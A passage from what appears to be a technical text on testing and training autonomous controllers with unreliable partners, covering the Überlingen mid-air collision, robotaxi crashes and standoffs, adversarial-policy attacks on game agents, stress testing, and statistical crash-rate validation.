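The controller noticed the danger with less than a minute left and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Within seconds, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The controller, unaware of the TCAS advisories, repeated his instruction and told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. The Boeing's pilots increased their rate of descent. At 23:35:32 the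 aircraft collided at almost a right angle, at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

German investigators concluded that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They would probably also have missed if neither crew had received an advisory, because the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision and would have passed below a Boeing that stayed level. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory to descend, which put them in the Tupolev's path because its crew had disobeyed their own advisory and descended too.

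The investigators named shortcomings at the Swiss air traffic control service and ambiguous procedures for using TCAS as the main causes. Russia disagreed about whether the crew had been free to comply with TCAS, arguing that they were already descending when it advised them to climb, and that the controller had wrongly told them the conflicting aircraft was above them. By this account, the crew deviated because they trusted the controller, who seemed to know more. A similar conflict had nearly caused a disaster in Japan in 2001, when the captain of a Boeing 747 obeyed a controller's order to descend although TCAS was telling the crew to climb, so the system's designers had been warned that crews might follow a controller instead of TCAS.

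The version of TCAS then in use could reverse its advisories during an encounter, but it could fail to do so when both aircraft were moving in the same vertical direction at nearly the same height, as happened over Überlingen. Version 7.1, whose standard appeared in 2008, monitors whether two aircraft keep converging despite their advisories. If it detects that one crew is not complying, it reverses the complying crew's advisory and changes the other crew's advisory to match. In an encounter like Überlingen, it would tell the Boeing's crew to climb while the Tupolev continued to descend. International rules also require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it.

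The redesign weakened the assumption about the partner but did not remove it. The earlier logic worked only if the other crew complied. The new logic can handle non-compliance, but only if it shows up in the aircraft's motion early enough for a reversal to work and at least one crew follows the reversal. Neither condition is guaranteed. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, found in 2017 that pilots followed advisories inaccurately in about a quarter of cases. A later section covers ACAS X, the successor to TCAS.

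A learned policy can choose a new action many times a second, so it can abandon a plan that the other aircraft is visibly not following. If it was trained with partners that do not comply, it might handle a situation like Überlingen better than the old TCAS did. But engineers could find and replace the faulty condition in TCAS because it was a written rule. In a neural network, the assumption that the other aircraft will climb may be spread over thousands of weights, and nobody may know it is there until a partner does not climb.

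### Two collisions caused by wrong predictions

Driverless cars have had collisions that also began with a wrong prediction of another vehicle's movement, though these were far less serious. On 23 March 2023, a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph, injuring nobody. The bus had pulled out from a stop and then slowed down. Cruise, which recalled the software in 300 cars, explained that the car had earlier detected both halves of the bus and identified them as one vehicle. When the rear half blocked its view of the front half, the car kept using the front half to predict the bus's movement. As a result, it braked too late for the rear half, which was slowing directly ahead.

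In the second case, on 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle across the neighbouring lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup, according to a company statement quoted in CDLLife's *Waymo issues recall after two self-driving cars hit the same towed pickup truck*. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo hit the same pickup. The company's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, attributed both collisions to the mismatch between the directions the two trucks were facing. Because of it, the car "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix*.

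The bus driver did nothing unusual, while the tow truck's driver was towing improperly, but in both cases the vehicle ahead moved differently from how the controller's model predicted. A partner can therefore deviate from a controller's assumptions while obeying every traffic law, and a list of illegal or bizarre manoeuvres would not have included what the bus did.

The second Waymo collision is more troubling than the first because the scene very probably triggered the error, so any Waymo arriving behind that tow truck had a high chance of making the same error. This is a real example of the danger described earlier, that copies of one controller fail together.

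When vehicles share software, a repair also reaches all of them. Waymo began updating its cars on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished in January. The recall, Waymo's first, covered about 444 vehicles, as Fronteras Desk reported in *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck*. A misconception among human drivers can't be corrected that quickly. This advantage depends on the first failure being mild, as it was here, because the engineers learned what to repair only after two cars had collided with something.

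### Standoffs between robotaxis

In October 2026 a bystander in Austin filmed a standoff between a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab on a narrow street with vehicles parked on both sides. According to the person who filmed it, the Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab reversed to make room, came forward again and reversed again without ending the standoff. 快科技 attributes the standoff to the companies' separate algorithms, which cannot negotiate with one another. That is plausible, but the video cannot confirm it because it does not show what the cars' software predicted or whether remote staff were helping.

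A second standoff in the city followed on 3 November. Chase Dowling, a passenger in a Cybercab, posted that a Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, just as another Waymo pulled up behind. Alvarez's account is based on these posts and photographs. The second Waymo did nothing wrong by queueing, but it blocked the Cybercab's way out. A deadlock can therefore get worse as more cars arrive, even if each of them behaves reasonably.

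Both accounts come from witnesses on social media, so they are evidence that such standoffs happen but very weak evidence of how often. They also don't show that cars from different companies are the main problem. On 6 December 2025, three Waymos from the same fleet got stuck on a dead-end street in San Francisco, and any convention they shared did not get them out. Two of them had made "minor contact at low speed", according to the company's statement in CarExpert. Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* reports that the street stayed blocked until a Waymo employee arrived. Ahmed Banafa, a technology expert quoted in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, suggests that this happens because each car acts on its own to stay safe, and too much caution in a tight space can produce indecision or small bumps.

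A deadlock is much less serious than a collision. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes another San Francisco case, in which 23 Waymos lined up behind a van that had apparently stopped in its lane. A double solid line kept them from passing. If such a queue lasted ten minutes, the 23 cars would lose a total of 13,800 seconds. On the scale of the earlier example, about 72 such queues would equal one crash. InsideEVs' *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Causes Gridlock On Austin Street* describes a jam of similar size in Austin, where roughly 20 Cruise cars clogged a street, some of them facing each other.

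Stopping is a safe response to most confusing partners, but not when it blocks someone who cannot wait. For a patient in an ambulance, a few minutes' delay may matter as much as a crash would. During the emergency response to a shooting in Austin in early 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance (The Texas Tribune, 2026; OECD, *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns*, 2026). The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*.

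Avoiding deadlock can also make collisions more likely. In the earlier example, the alternative to relying on the partner was a 2-second wait. If the alternative is a ten-minute standoff, relying on the partner saves 600 seconds and is worthwhile at any failure rate below about 600 in a million. An agent whose reward penalises lost time will therefore rationally accept 300 times as much risk to end the standoff. This may be sensible at walking pace, where a crash does little damage. It would be dangerous if the policy were equally assertive on faster roads, where other cars have less time to react. *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo As Autonomous Rivals Cross Paths* (Shaikh, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a driverless Tesla in Austin swerved to avoid a Waymo that appeared to cross the yellow centre lines. The source is an influencer's video, but it shows an encounter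 that neither car could have resolved by waiting.

### What Waymo's safety record shows

Waymo runs a large robotaxi fleet in city traffic, and its good safety record suggests that competence that depends on partners does not readily lead to catastrophe. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). It also found 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to Alvarez. A separate analysis covered in Archer (2026), *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, also found robotaxis safer than human drivers, with the widest gap in Phoenix.

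Partners often deviated from expected behaviour during these miles. Drivers ran red lights, cyclists changed course unexpectedly and delivery drivers stopped wherever they liked. The cars coped with nearly all of these deviations, which is strong evidence that a controller can keep working when its partners behave unexpectedly.

The record also limits the argument's conclusion. If, for illustration, a robotaxi met one car per mile that had to yield to it, 270 million miles would contain 540 failures at the break-even rate of two per million meetings. If most of these had ended in crashes, they would be easy to see in the statistics. An average over very many real meetings can therefore be strong evidence about safety, provided that the partners stay the same. The conclusion still holds for averages from simulators, small tests, and traffic that differs from what the controller will meet next.

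Nearly all the partners in Waymo's record were human, so the record is little guide to safety on streets where several companies' robotaxis make up much of the traffic. Deaths are also too rare for a firm estimate of the death rate. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so even at that average rate there would be only about three deaths in 270 million miles. The record also reflects Waymo's maps, remote staff, careful choice of routes and engineered safeguards, and public information does not show how much the learned policies contributed.

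A low failure rate per mile also doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. The average can be the same for a fleet whose cars each have an accident on a different day and a fleet whose cars all stall in the same power cut. Tsipursky (2026) raises a related doubt in the opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, asking what a robotaxi that is safer on an average road will do when conditions become unruly.

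People may also react to the cars in ways that cause crashes. Over four years, 43 of the 88 police-reported crashes involving Waymos in the Phoenix area were hit-and-runs in which the other driver fled, according to Focal News' *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026). Experts quoted in the article suggest that confusion and the cars' sudden braking may play a part. Waymo disputes that its cars are more prone to such incidents. Drivers who flee have often done something wrong, so the figure is at least as consistent with other people causing many of these crashes as with the experts' explanation. If sudden braking does surprise the drivers behind, the controller is the one behaving unexpectedly.

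Some crashes cannot be prevented by any policy. On 16 November 2026, at about 11:15 a.m., two Waymos were stopped at an intersection on Van Buren Street in Phoenix when an oncoming SUV struck one of them. The impact pushed that car into the next lane, where it hit the other Waymo, and it also hit the vehicle behind. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, takes this account from local news reports and Waymo's statement. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported that three people went to hospital, one of them with life-threatening injuries. That person was the SUV's driver. Police said that speed may have contributed, but they had no estimate of it and were still investigating.

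A car waiting at a traffic light with a vehicle behind it and another beside it has almost nowhere to go. An SUV approaching at 100 km/h leaves the controller less than two seconds to react once it is 50 metres away, and for part of that time the SUV might still brake. Driving into the intersection to escape would put other people at risk. In June 2026, a speeding SUV in Scottsdale, Arizona, crossed two lanes and struck a Waymo waiting at a red light, according to the company's report to NHTSA in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

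Such crashes count in a fleet's injury statistics but are not evidence of a defect in its policy. No one can truthfully promise that a robotaxi will never be in a serious collision, because other drivers can cause crashes that no software could avoid. A developer may be able to truthfully claim that the robotaxi will not cause a serious collision while other vehicles stay within stated speeds and lanes. Engineers can test this narrower claim by looking for partners that stay within those limits and still make the controller crash.

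## Searching for partners that make a controller fail

A safety claim about every partner within stated limits covers far more partners than anyone can test, so the test result depends on which partners the testers choose. They can write partners by hand, train a partner to defeat the controller, disturb the controller's usual partners in many systematic ways, or search a simulator for the most likely accidents.

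### Tests written by hand

Programmers check ordinary software with unit tests, which give the program awkward inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to learned agents that work alongside people. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each serving earns both of them 20 points.

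The researchers did not rely on the average score because an average over the training partners hides rare failures. Trials with people are more realistic, but human play varied so much in early attempts that only huge samples would have been informative. People also change their behaviour once an agent is in use, so the results of even a large trial would become outdated.

The suite contains ten kinds of situation in three categories. State tests present an unusual kitchen, such as one with a finished soup left on a counter, where the right response is the same whatever the partner does. In agent tests, the right response depends on the partner, who may be blocking the onion dispenser or trying to get past. In agent tests with memory, the partner stands still or acts at random. The agent can recognise this only by remembering what the partner has done, and it should then take over the partner's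 jobs. The researchers wrote several versions of each situation with slightly different starting positions, because a learned agent can pass one version and fail a nearly identical one. They ran the tests 50 times and counted the successes.

No agent trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with a neural network) scored above 65 percent. Higher scores were possible, since a hand-designed planner, which lists the jobs to be done and picks one, scored 86 percent on the state tests, 95 percent on the agent tests and 75 percent on the memory tests. The planner did better than the learned agents even on the memory tests, although it keeps almost no record of the past and their networks had memory.

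Changes to training often affected test scores and average reward differently. The researchers measured reward with 20 partner models that the agents had not trained with. When they started training games from situations taken from games between people, test scores rose in nearly every category but reward stayed level or fell, so a developer who looked only at reward would have rejected the change. When they trained agents with a mixture of two types of partner model instead of one, reward rose clearly but test scores hardly moved.

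A suite like this can only contain situations that somebody has thought of. Knott and colleagues looked for more by watching trained agents and playing with them, but they warn that even a perfect score would not show that an agent is robust. They also left out the relatively few situations in which the right response was unclear. If both cooks have empty hands, for example, either can fetch the dish as long as the other fetches the onion. Conventions matter most in these situations, so the suite is better at detecting trouble with broken or obstructive partners than with partners who follow a different convention. A driving test in which two cars reach a gap at the same moment would be hard to score for the same reason, since neither car has a single right response.

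### Partners trained to beat the controller

Automated search can find failures that no tester would think of. Testers freeze the controller and train a partner to defeat it, as in the blocker game described earlier. This gives them the trained partner and its win rate against the controller.

Finding a partner that makes a controller fail can take relatively little training. Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent of the at least 680 million used to train each victim. To test whether the adversarial blocker was winning simply because its body on the ground was an obstacle, the researchers hid its position from the runner. The runner then won 99 percent of the time. Against a normal blocker, hiding the position raised the blocker's win rate from 47 to 78 percent. The adversary had therefore been winning because of how the runner reacted to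 seeing it, not because it was physically in the way.

These simulated robots were not especially skilled, and a stronger policy might not have had this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested that possibility on KataGo, the strongest public program that plays Go. An adversary trained with less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo won more than 97 percent of games when KataGo played at a superhuman setting. KataGo explores possible continuations before each move, and the adversary still won 72 percent of games when KataGo explored 10 million positions per move.

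Most amateurs could beat the adversary. It beat KataGo by steering the game into positions where KataGo failed to detect that a large ring-shaped group of its own stones was about to be captured. It also beat other superhuman programs it had never trained against, and human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

KataGo's self-play had evidently stopped well short of an equilibrium policy, which no opponent could have exploited, and its results against strong opponents did not reveal this. Go is also an easier case than driving. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points out that a Go opponent can only place a stone or pass, and that Go programs are far better than any human. Other road users can act in many more ways, and driving controllers are not far better than every human driver.

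After the first attack, KataGo's developer added positions from it to the program's training, and the new version never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the new version, using 8 percent of the computation spent on the defence, and its win rate rose from zero to 92 percent. Defeating every known adversary is therefore weak evidence that a new search would fail to find a winning one. The researchers suggest that the amount of computation needed to train a winning adversary is a more useful measure. They also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, and it had the same weakness. Self-play is therefore a likely cause, since a program that trains against copies of itself never meets an opponent that exploits the weakness they share.

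Finding an adversary that beats a controller proves that the controller has a weakness, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is robust, because the search may have been poor. In one series of experiments by Tseng and colleagues, several versions of KataGo seemed to resist attack until a later adversary beat all of them. The researchers concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. The next section covers adversarial training, in which the controller trains against such opponents.

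### Attacks through one member of a team

Disrupting one member of a cooperative team can make the whole team fail. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked a trained StarCraft II team by altering what a single member observed. That member received 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the alterations added up to 8.3 on average, or less than 0.1 per number if spread evenly. The team's win rate fell from 98.9 percent to zero, and the damage was almost as great as if the attacker had controlled the member's actions. The attacker needed access to the internals of that member's neural network, which few outsiders would have.

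*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested teams trained with two common algorithms, QMIX and MAPPO, in battles with equal numbers on each side. One test slightly altered what the agents observed. The other replaced one member with a "traitor" trained to make the team lose. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 32 games that the team won.

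| Team | Normal play | Altered observations | One traitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five units, QMIX | 96.9 | 9.4 | 0 |
| Five units, MAPPO | 100 | 65.6 | 0 |
| Eleven units, QMIX | 100 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Eleven units, MAPPO | 100 | 31.3 | 0 |

MAPPO held up much better than QMIX when observations were wrong, but it had no advantage against a traitor. A developer who ran only the observation test would have chosen MAPPO without learning how it behaves with a bad teammate. Some of the drop in the last column comes from being outnumbered. A team of five with a traitor is fighting four against five, and it would probably lose more often even if the traitor stood still. Losing one unit matters less in a team of eleven, yet those teams did almost as badly.

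Physical robots have shown a milder effect. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, worked with ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. They trained one robot in a simulator to disrupt the others, froze its policy and ran it in a real arena ten times for each attack method. Under earlier methods, the adversary drove off and the other robots gathered as usual. Under the new method, one robot left the group to join the adversary. This shows that such an attack can carry over from a simulator to hardware. It doesn't show that one adversary can make a whole swarm fail, because the other eight robots still gathered.

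In StarCraft the same method did more harm. Recordings show that the adversary's movements split the team, so that some units reached the enemy while others were still on their way. The units then shot at different targets instead of concentrating on one. Each unit kept fighting, but the team had lost the timing that made it effective. A test that checked the units one at a time would have missed this.

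### What an adversary should be allowed to do

A partner with complete freedom can make any controller fail at a cooperative task. Knott and colleagues observe that an adversarial cook could stand at the serving point and prevent any soup from being delivered. On a road, an oncoming driver can swerve across the line at the last moment. If a test counts these cases as failures, every controller fails it, and the result does not help anyone choose between controllers.

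One response is to count only the reward that a better controller could have earned. With $J(\pi,\sigma)$ again standing for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ with partner $\sigma$, and $\Sigma$ for the set of permitted partners, the adversary would look for

$$\max_{\sigma \in \Sigma}\Big[\max_{\pi'} J(\pi',\sigma) - J(\pi,\sigma)\Big]$$

The quantity in brackets is called regret. It is zero when the partner is a cook who blocks the serving point, because no policy $\pi'$ could have scored anything. Regret is less fair when the controller is driving and another car swerves at the last moment. The best $\pi'$ for that particular partner would have pulled over well in advance, so regret counts the crash against the controller even though it had no way to foresee the swerve.

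A comparison with people avoids this problem. Tseng and colleagues ask whether an adversary can make a Go program commit a losing blunder that a human would not, given the same board and no advance knowledge. The equivalent in driving would be a crash that an attentive person in the same seat would have avoided. Someone has to judge each crash against this standard, which is slow and leaves room for dispute.

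Testers can also restrict the partner directly. *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance* (2024) proposes a test vehicle that challenges the controller but has to stay safe itself, which rules out ramming. Results from the simulated robots suggest that such a rule makes a difference. In a sumo game where any robot that fell down lost at once, the adversary of Gleave and colleagues could not lie on the floor, so it knelt in the middle of the ring. One opponent fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other opponents, the adversary won 62 and 45 percent of games, which was worse than ordinary opponents did.

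Every restriction excludes some real partners, however. An adversary that must try to stay safe, for example, cannot represent a drunk driver or a stalled lorry. Knott and colleagues add that a controller that copes with a restricted adversary may still not cope with people. The restriction is in effect an assumption about partners, and the test result holds only under that assumption.

### Disturbing a team in many ways

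Testers who limit the size of a disturbance can compare the effects of different disturbances of the same size. Li and colleagues did this in the 82,620 experiments mentioned earlier. They trained teams for 18 tasks in four settings: robot hands that handle objects together, groups of quadrotors, traffic signals, and voltage control on a power grid. The experiments combined 34 versions of each team's training settings, 18 tasks, five repetitions with different random numbers, and 27 conditions ($34 \times 18 \times 5 \times 27 = 82{,}620$).

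One of the 27 conditions was normal operation. The other 26 came from 13 disturbances, each used once to test robustness and once to test resilience. Six disturbances affected the agents' observations and six affected their actions. Each set of six combined three ways of choosing the disturbance (at random, step by step to do the most immediate harm, or learned by an adversary) with two ways of applying it (slightly to every agent, or more strongly to a single agent). The thirteenth disturbance varied physical properties such as mass and speed, and the researchers kept the worst result of 50 draws.

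The study defines its two measures precisely. If $u$ is a disturbance drawn from the set $\mathcal{U}$, the robustness of a policy $\pi$ is the reward it earns while $u$ is active:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Resilience is the reward it earns afterwards. The researchers let the disturbance push the team into some state $s_u$, remove the disturbance, and start counting from there:

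$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_u}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge t_u} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_{t_u} = s_u\Big]$$

A policy can keep a quadrotor steady in constant noise but be unable to recover from an unusual position, because its training included few such positions. Another policy may recover from almost any starting point but lack the fine control needed to handle constant noise.

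Teams that did well in normal operation also tended to do well under mild disturbances, but this link weakened steadily as the disturbances did more damage. Normal performance is therefore a poor guide to how a team will handle the severe disturbances that matter for safety.

Protecting a team against one kind of disturbance did not reliably protect it against another, and the training algorithm had some influence on which kinds a team could handle. Teams trained with the MADDPG algorithm coped better with disturbed actions, which the researchers attribute to the random noise that MADDPG adds to actions throughout training. Teams trained with MAPPO or a related algorithm coped better with disturbed observations. MAPPO showed the same pattern in StarCraft, where it withstood altered observations but lost every game with a traitor.

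Training against random disruptions can also be a poor substitute for training against deliberate ones. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies agents that learn simple card games by self-play while an adversary removes some of their possible actions. One version of training with randomly removed actions raised the agent's average score against the adversary from −2.45 to −1.82, but another, which kept the same random actions unavailable for longer, left it at −2.64. The paper concludes that an agent needs protection at the moments when losing an action does the most harm.

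In the study by Li and colleagues, hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, mattered more than the choice of algorithm in nine of the 18 tasks. One common setting makes all agents share a single network. This speeds up learning, but in these tasks it often reduced performance, robustness and resilience together. The researchers suggest that agents with different jobs need different policies, and that a shared policy is more vulnerable when something goes wrong with the other agents. They found that sharing could help when the agents were alike.

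Choosing the best settings for each task, without a new algorithm, raised normal performance by 53 percent, robustness by 35 percent and resilience by 60 percent on average. But the researchers selected the settings using the same measures they reported, so the gain could well be smaller against a disturbance outside the thirteen tested.

Both definitions average over disturbances, so a team that handles twelve of them perfectly and fails disastrously at one can score higher than a team that handles all of them tolerably. Both also measure reward, so a traffic jam and a collision can lower the score equally if the designers give them the same penalty. The resilience test covers only disturbances that end, not a partner that stalls in a narrow street and stays there.

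### Searching for the likeliest accidents

Aviation engineers have long struggled to find failures in good systems, because a simulator with realistic random traffic can run for a very long time without a collision. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) justifies this with the example of an oncoming car that swerves at the last moment. A search for any failure would keep returning that crash, which nobody can prevent.

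The method needs a simulator, a definition of failure, and a model of how probable each disturbance is. A disturbance $x_t$ can be a gust of wind, an error in a sensor or a move by another vehicle. If $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is its probability density in state $s_t$, the search looks for the sequence that solves

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_T} \; \sum_{t=0}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in a failure}$$

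Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the result is the most probable path to an accident. In an invented example, a head-on swerve has a chance of one in a billion. A different crash needs three smaller deviations: the other driver brakes late (one in 10), drifts slightly (one in 20) and then hesitates (one in 50). Together these have a chance of one in 10,000. The logarithms are about −20.7 for the swerve and −9.2 for the three deviations, so the search returns the deviations. These are also more useful to an engineer, because a better controller could probably deal with them.

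Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They treated the simulator as a black box and controlled only its random numbers, which they chose using a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique KataGo also uses to explore moves. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

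The researchers searched encounters between two aircraft and between three. They also ran ACAS X alongside the older TCAS and looked for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. An accident that TCAS prevented was clearly preventable, so this comparison avoids much of the argument about whether any system could have prevented it. The ACAS X developers received the results while they could still change the design.

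The simulator included a model of how pilots respond. If that model had assumed that pilots always obey, the search could never have found an encounter like the one over Überlingen. The probability of the most likely path to failure is also a poor guide to the total risk. One controller might have a single path to failure with a chance of one in 10,000, while another has a million separate paths with a chance of one in 100 million each. The second controller fails a hundred times as often, even though each of its paths is much less likely. And because the search only samples possible futures, finding no failures does not prove that none exist.

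### Estimating a crash rate in less time

To learn how often a controller crashes, testers have to bring the natural frequency of each deviation back into the result. Suppose that oncoming drivers fail to yield once in 100,000 meetings. Testers can make this happen once in 10 and then count each resulting crash as only one ten-thousandth of a crash. If 10,000 test meetings produce 50 crashes, the estimate is

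$$\frac{50}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

or one crash in two million natural meetings. In general, if $P(x)$ is the natural probability of a test drive $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the test traffic, each crash gets the weight $P(x)/q(x)$. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It gives the right answer on average as long as the test traffic can produce every crash that natural traffic can.

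The difficult part is deciding which car should misbehave and when. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to do this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. Ordinary training fails because almost nothing in normal traffic leads to a crash, so the few informative moments are outnumbered by millions of uninformative ones. They therefore removed the uninformative moments and joined the critical ones together. In one experiment this removed 99.3 percent of all time steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had learned nothing.

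In the test traffic, most cars drive like the people in recorded data. Occasionally, a selected car makes a hostile move with a learned probability. In 400-metre drives on a simulated two-lane motorway, the tested car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives in natural traffic and about once in 312 in the test traffic. After weighting, both gave the same crash rate. Estimating that rate to a set precision took 190 million drives in natural traffic and 91,000 on average in the test traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Reported speed-ups across all the experiments ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 times. The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks in Michigan while a computer fed it simulated traffic, so it could have virtual crashes without hitting anything.

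According to Michigan Engineering (2023), Shuo Feng expects the method to help validate medical robots and aerospace systems too. It would need a good model of natural behaviour in those fields. There are large collections of driving recordings, but there may be hardly any recordings of drones from two manufacturers flying in the same airspace.

Later work has mostly refined this approach. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adapts the test traffic to the vehicle under test, because the moves that best expose one controller's weaknesses may reveal little about another's. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) still lists dense learning and the search for critical scenarios among current methods. It adds a continuous measure of danger, which provides a learning signal even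 when no crash occurs.

Feng and colleagues' estimate is unbiased in the sense that it agrees on average with the result in their model of natural traffic. If the model gives a manoeuvre a one-in-a-billion chance but real drivers make it one time in a million, the estimate will give the resulting crashes a thousandth of their true weight. The recordings also contain no robotaxis from other companies and no drivers who have adapted to robotaxis.

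One advantage of accelerated testing is that, when partners change, engineers can update the crash estimate without running new tests. In the example above, if drivers now fail to yield once in 10,000 meetings, engineers can multiply the weights by ten to get a new estimate of five crashes per million meetings. This works only for behaviour that the test traffic already included.

### How many clean meetings are enough

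Testers who do not trust a model of traffic can count failures in real meetings. A record without failures still leaves room for a positive failure rate. If the controller fails with probability $p$ in each meeting, and the meetings are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the record does not rule out with 95 percent confidence:

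$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 3,000 meetings without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 meetings. To show that the rate is below two in a million, the break-even rate in the previous section's example, a developer needs 1.5 million meetings without a failure. A fleet of 250 cars, each having 20 such meetings a day, would take 300 days to reach that number. If one failure occurred during that time, the developer would need about 2.4 million meetings in total.

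Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made the same calculation for road deaths and concluded that developers could not show their cars to be safe by test driving alone. Americans were dying on the road at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless fleet did no worse, developers would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

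That figure applies only if the cars cause no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars had deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20 percent would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough for those. Waymo has since driven almost 275 million miles, but largely by carrying passengers, so the evidence came after the cars were in service. Kalra and Paddock's argument about what developers can show beforehand still holds.

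The assumption that meetings are independent is also optimistic. Ten thousand meetings in one quiet suburb repeat much the same situation, so a developer learns less from them than from ten thousand meetings across a country. The assumption is even weaker for copies of one controller, which tend to fail together.

A change in the mix of partners weakens such a record the most. Suppose a fleet has completed its 1.5 million clean meetings, and 1 percent of them, or 15,000, were with another company's robotaxis. For those partners alone, the record supports only the claim that the failure rate is at most 3 in 15,000, or 200 in a million. While they make up 1 percent of traffic, that rate would add two failures per million meetings overall. If their share grows to 30 percent, the same rate would add 60 per million, which is 30 times the break-even rate, although neither the controller nor the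 other company's software has changed. To support the original claim in the new traffic, the developer would need about 450,000 clean meetings with those robotaxis, even if no other kind of partner caused failures.

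## Training with faulty and unfamiliar partners

Once engineers know which partners make a controller fail, they can add those partners to its training. They must then decide how much weight to give them, because the policy with the highest average reward may still crash with a few partners, but training a policy to avoid every crash may keep it from completing its task.

### Choosing what to optimise

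Suppose the training partners form a set $\Sigma$, and the controller meets partner $\sigma$ with probability $p(\sigma)$. With $J(\pi,\sigma)$ again standing for the expected reward, the usual objective is the best average:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim p}\big[J(\pi,\sigma)\big]$$

Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, give essentially this formula for zero-shot coordination, which means working well with an independently trained or human partner at the first meeting. The alternative is to judge each policy only by the partner it does worst with:

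$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma} \; J(\pi,\sigma)$$

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes a game against an imaginary opponent, in which engineers treat whatever they are unsure about as a player whose interests are the opposite of the controller's. In minimax training, an algorithm alternates between training an adversary to lower the controller's reward and training the controller against that adversary.

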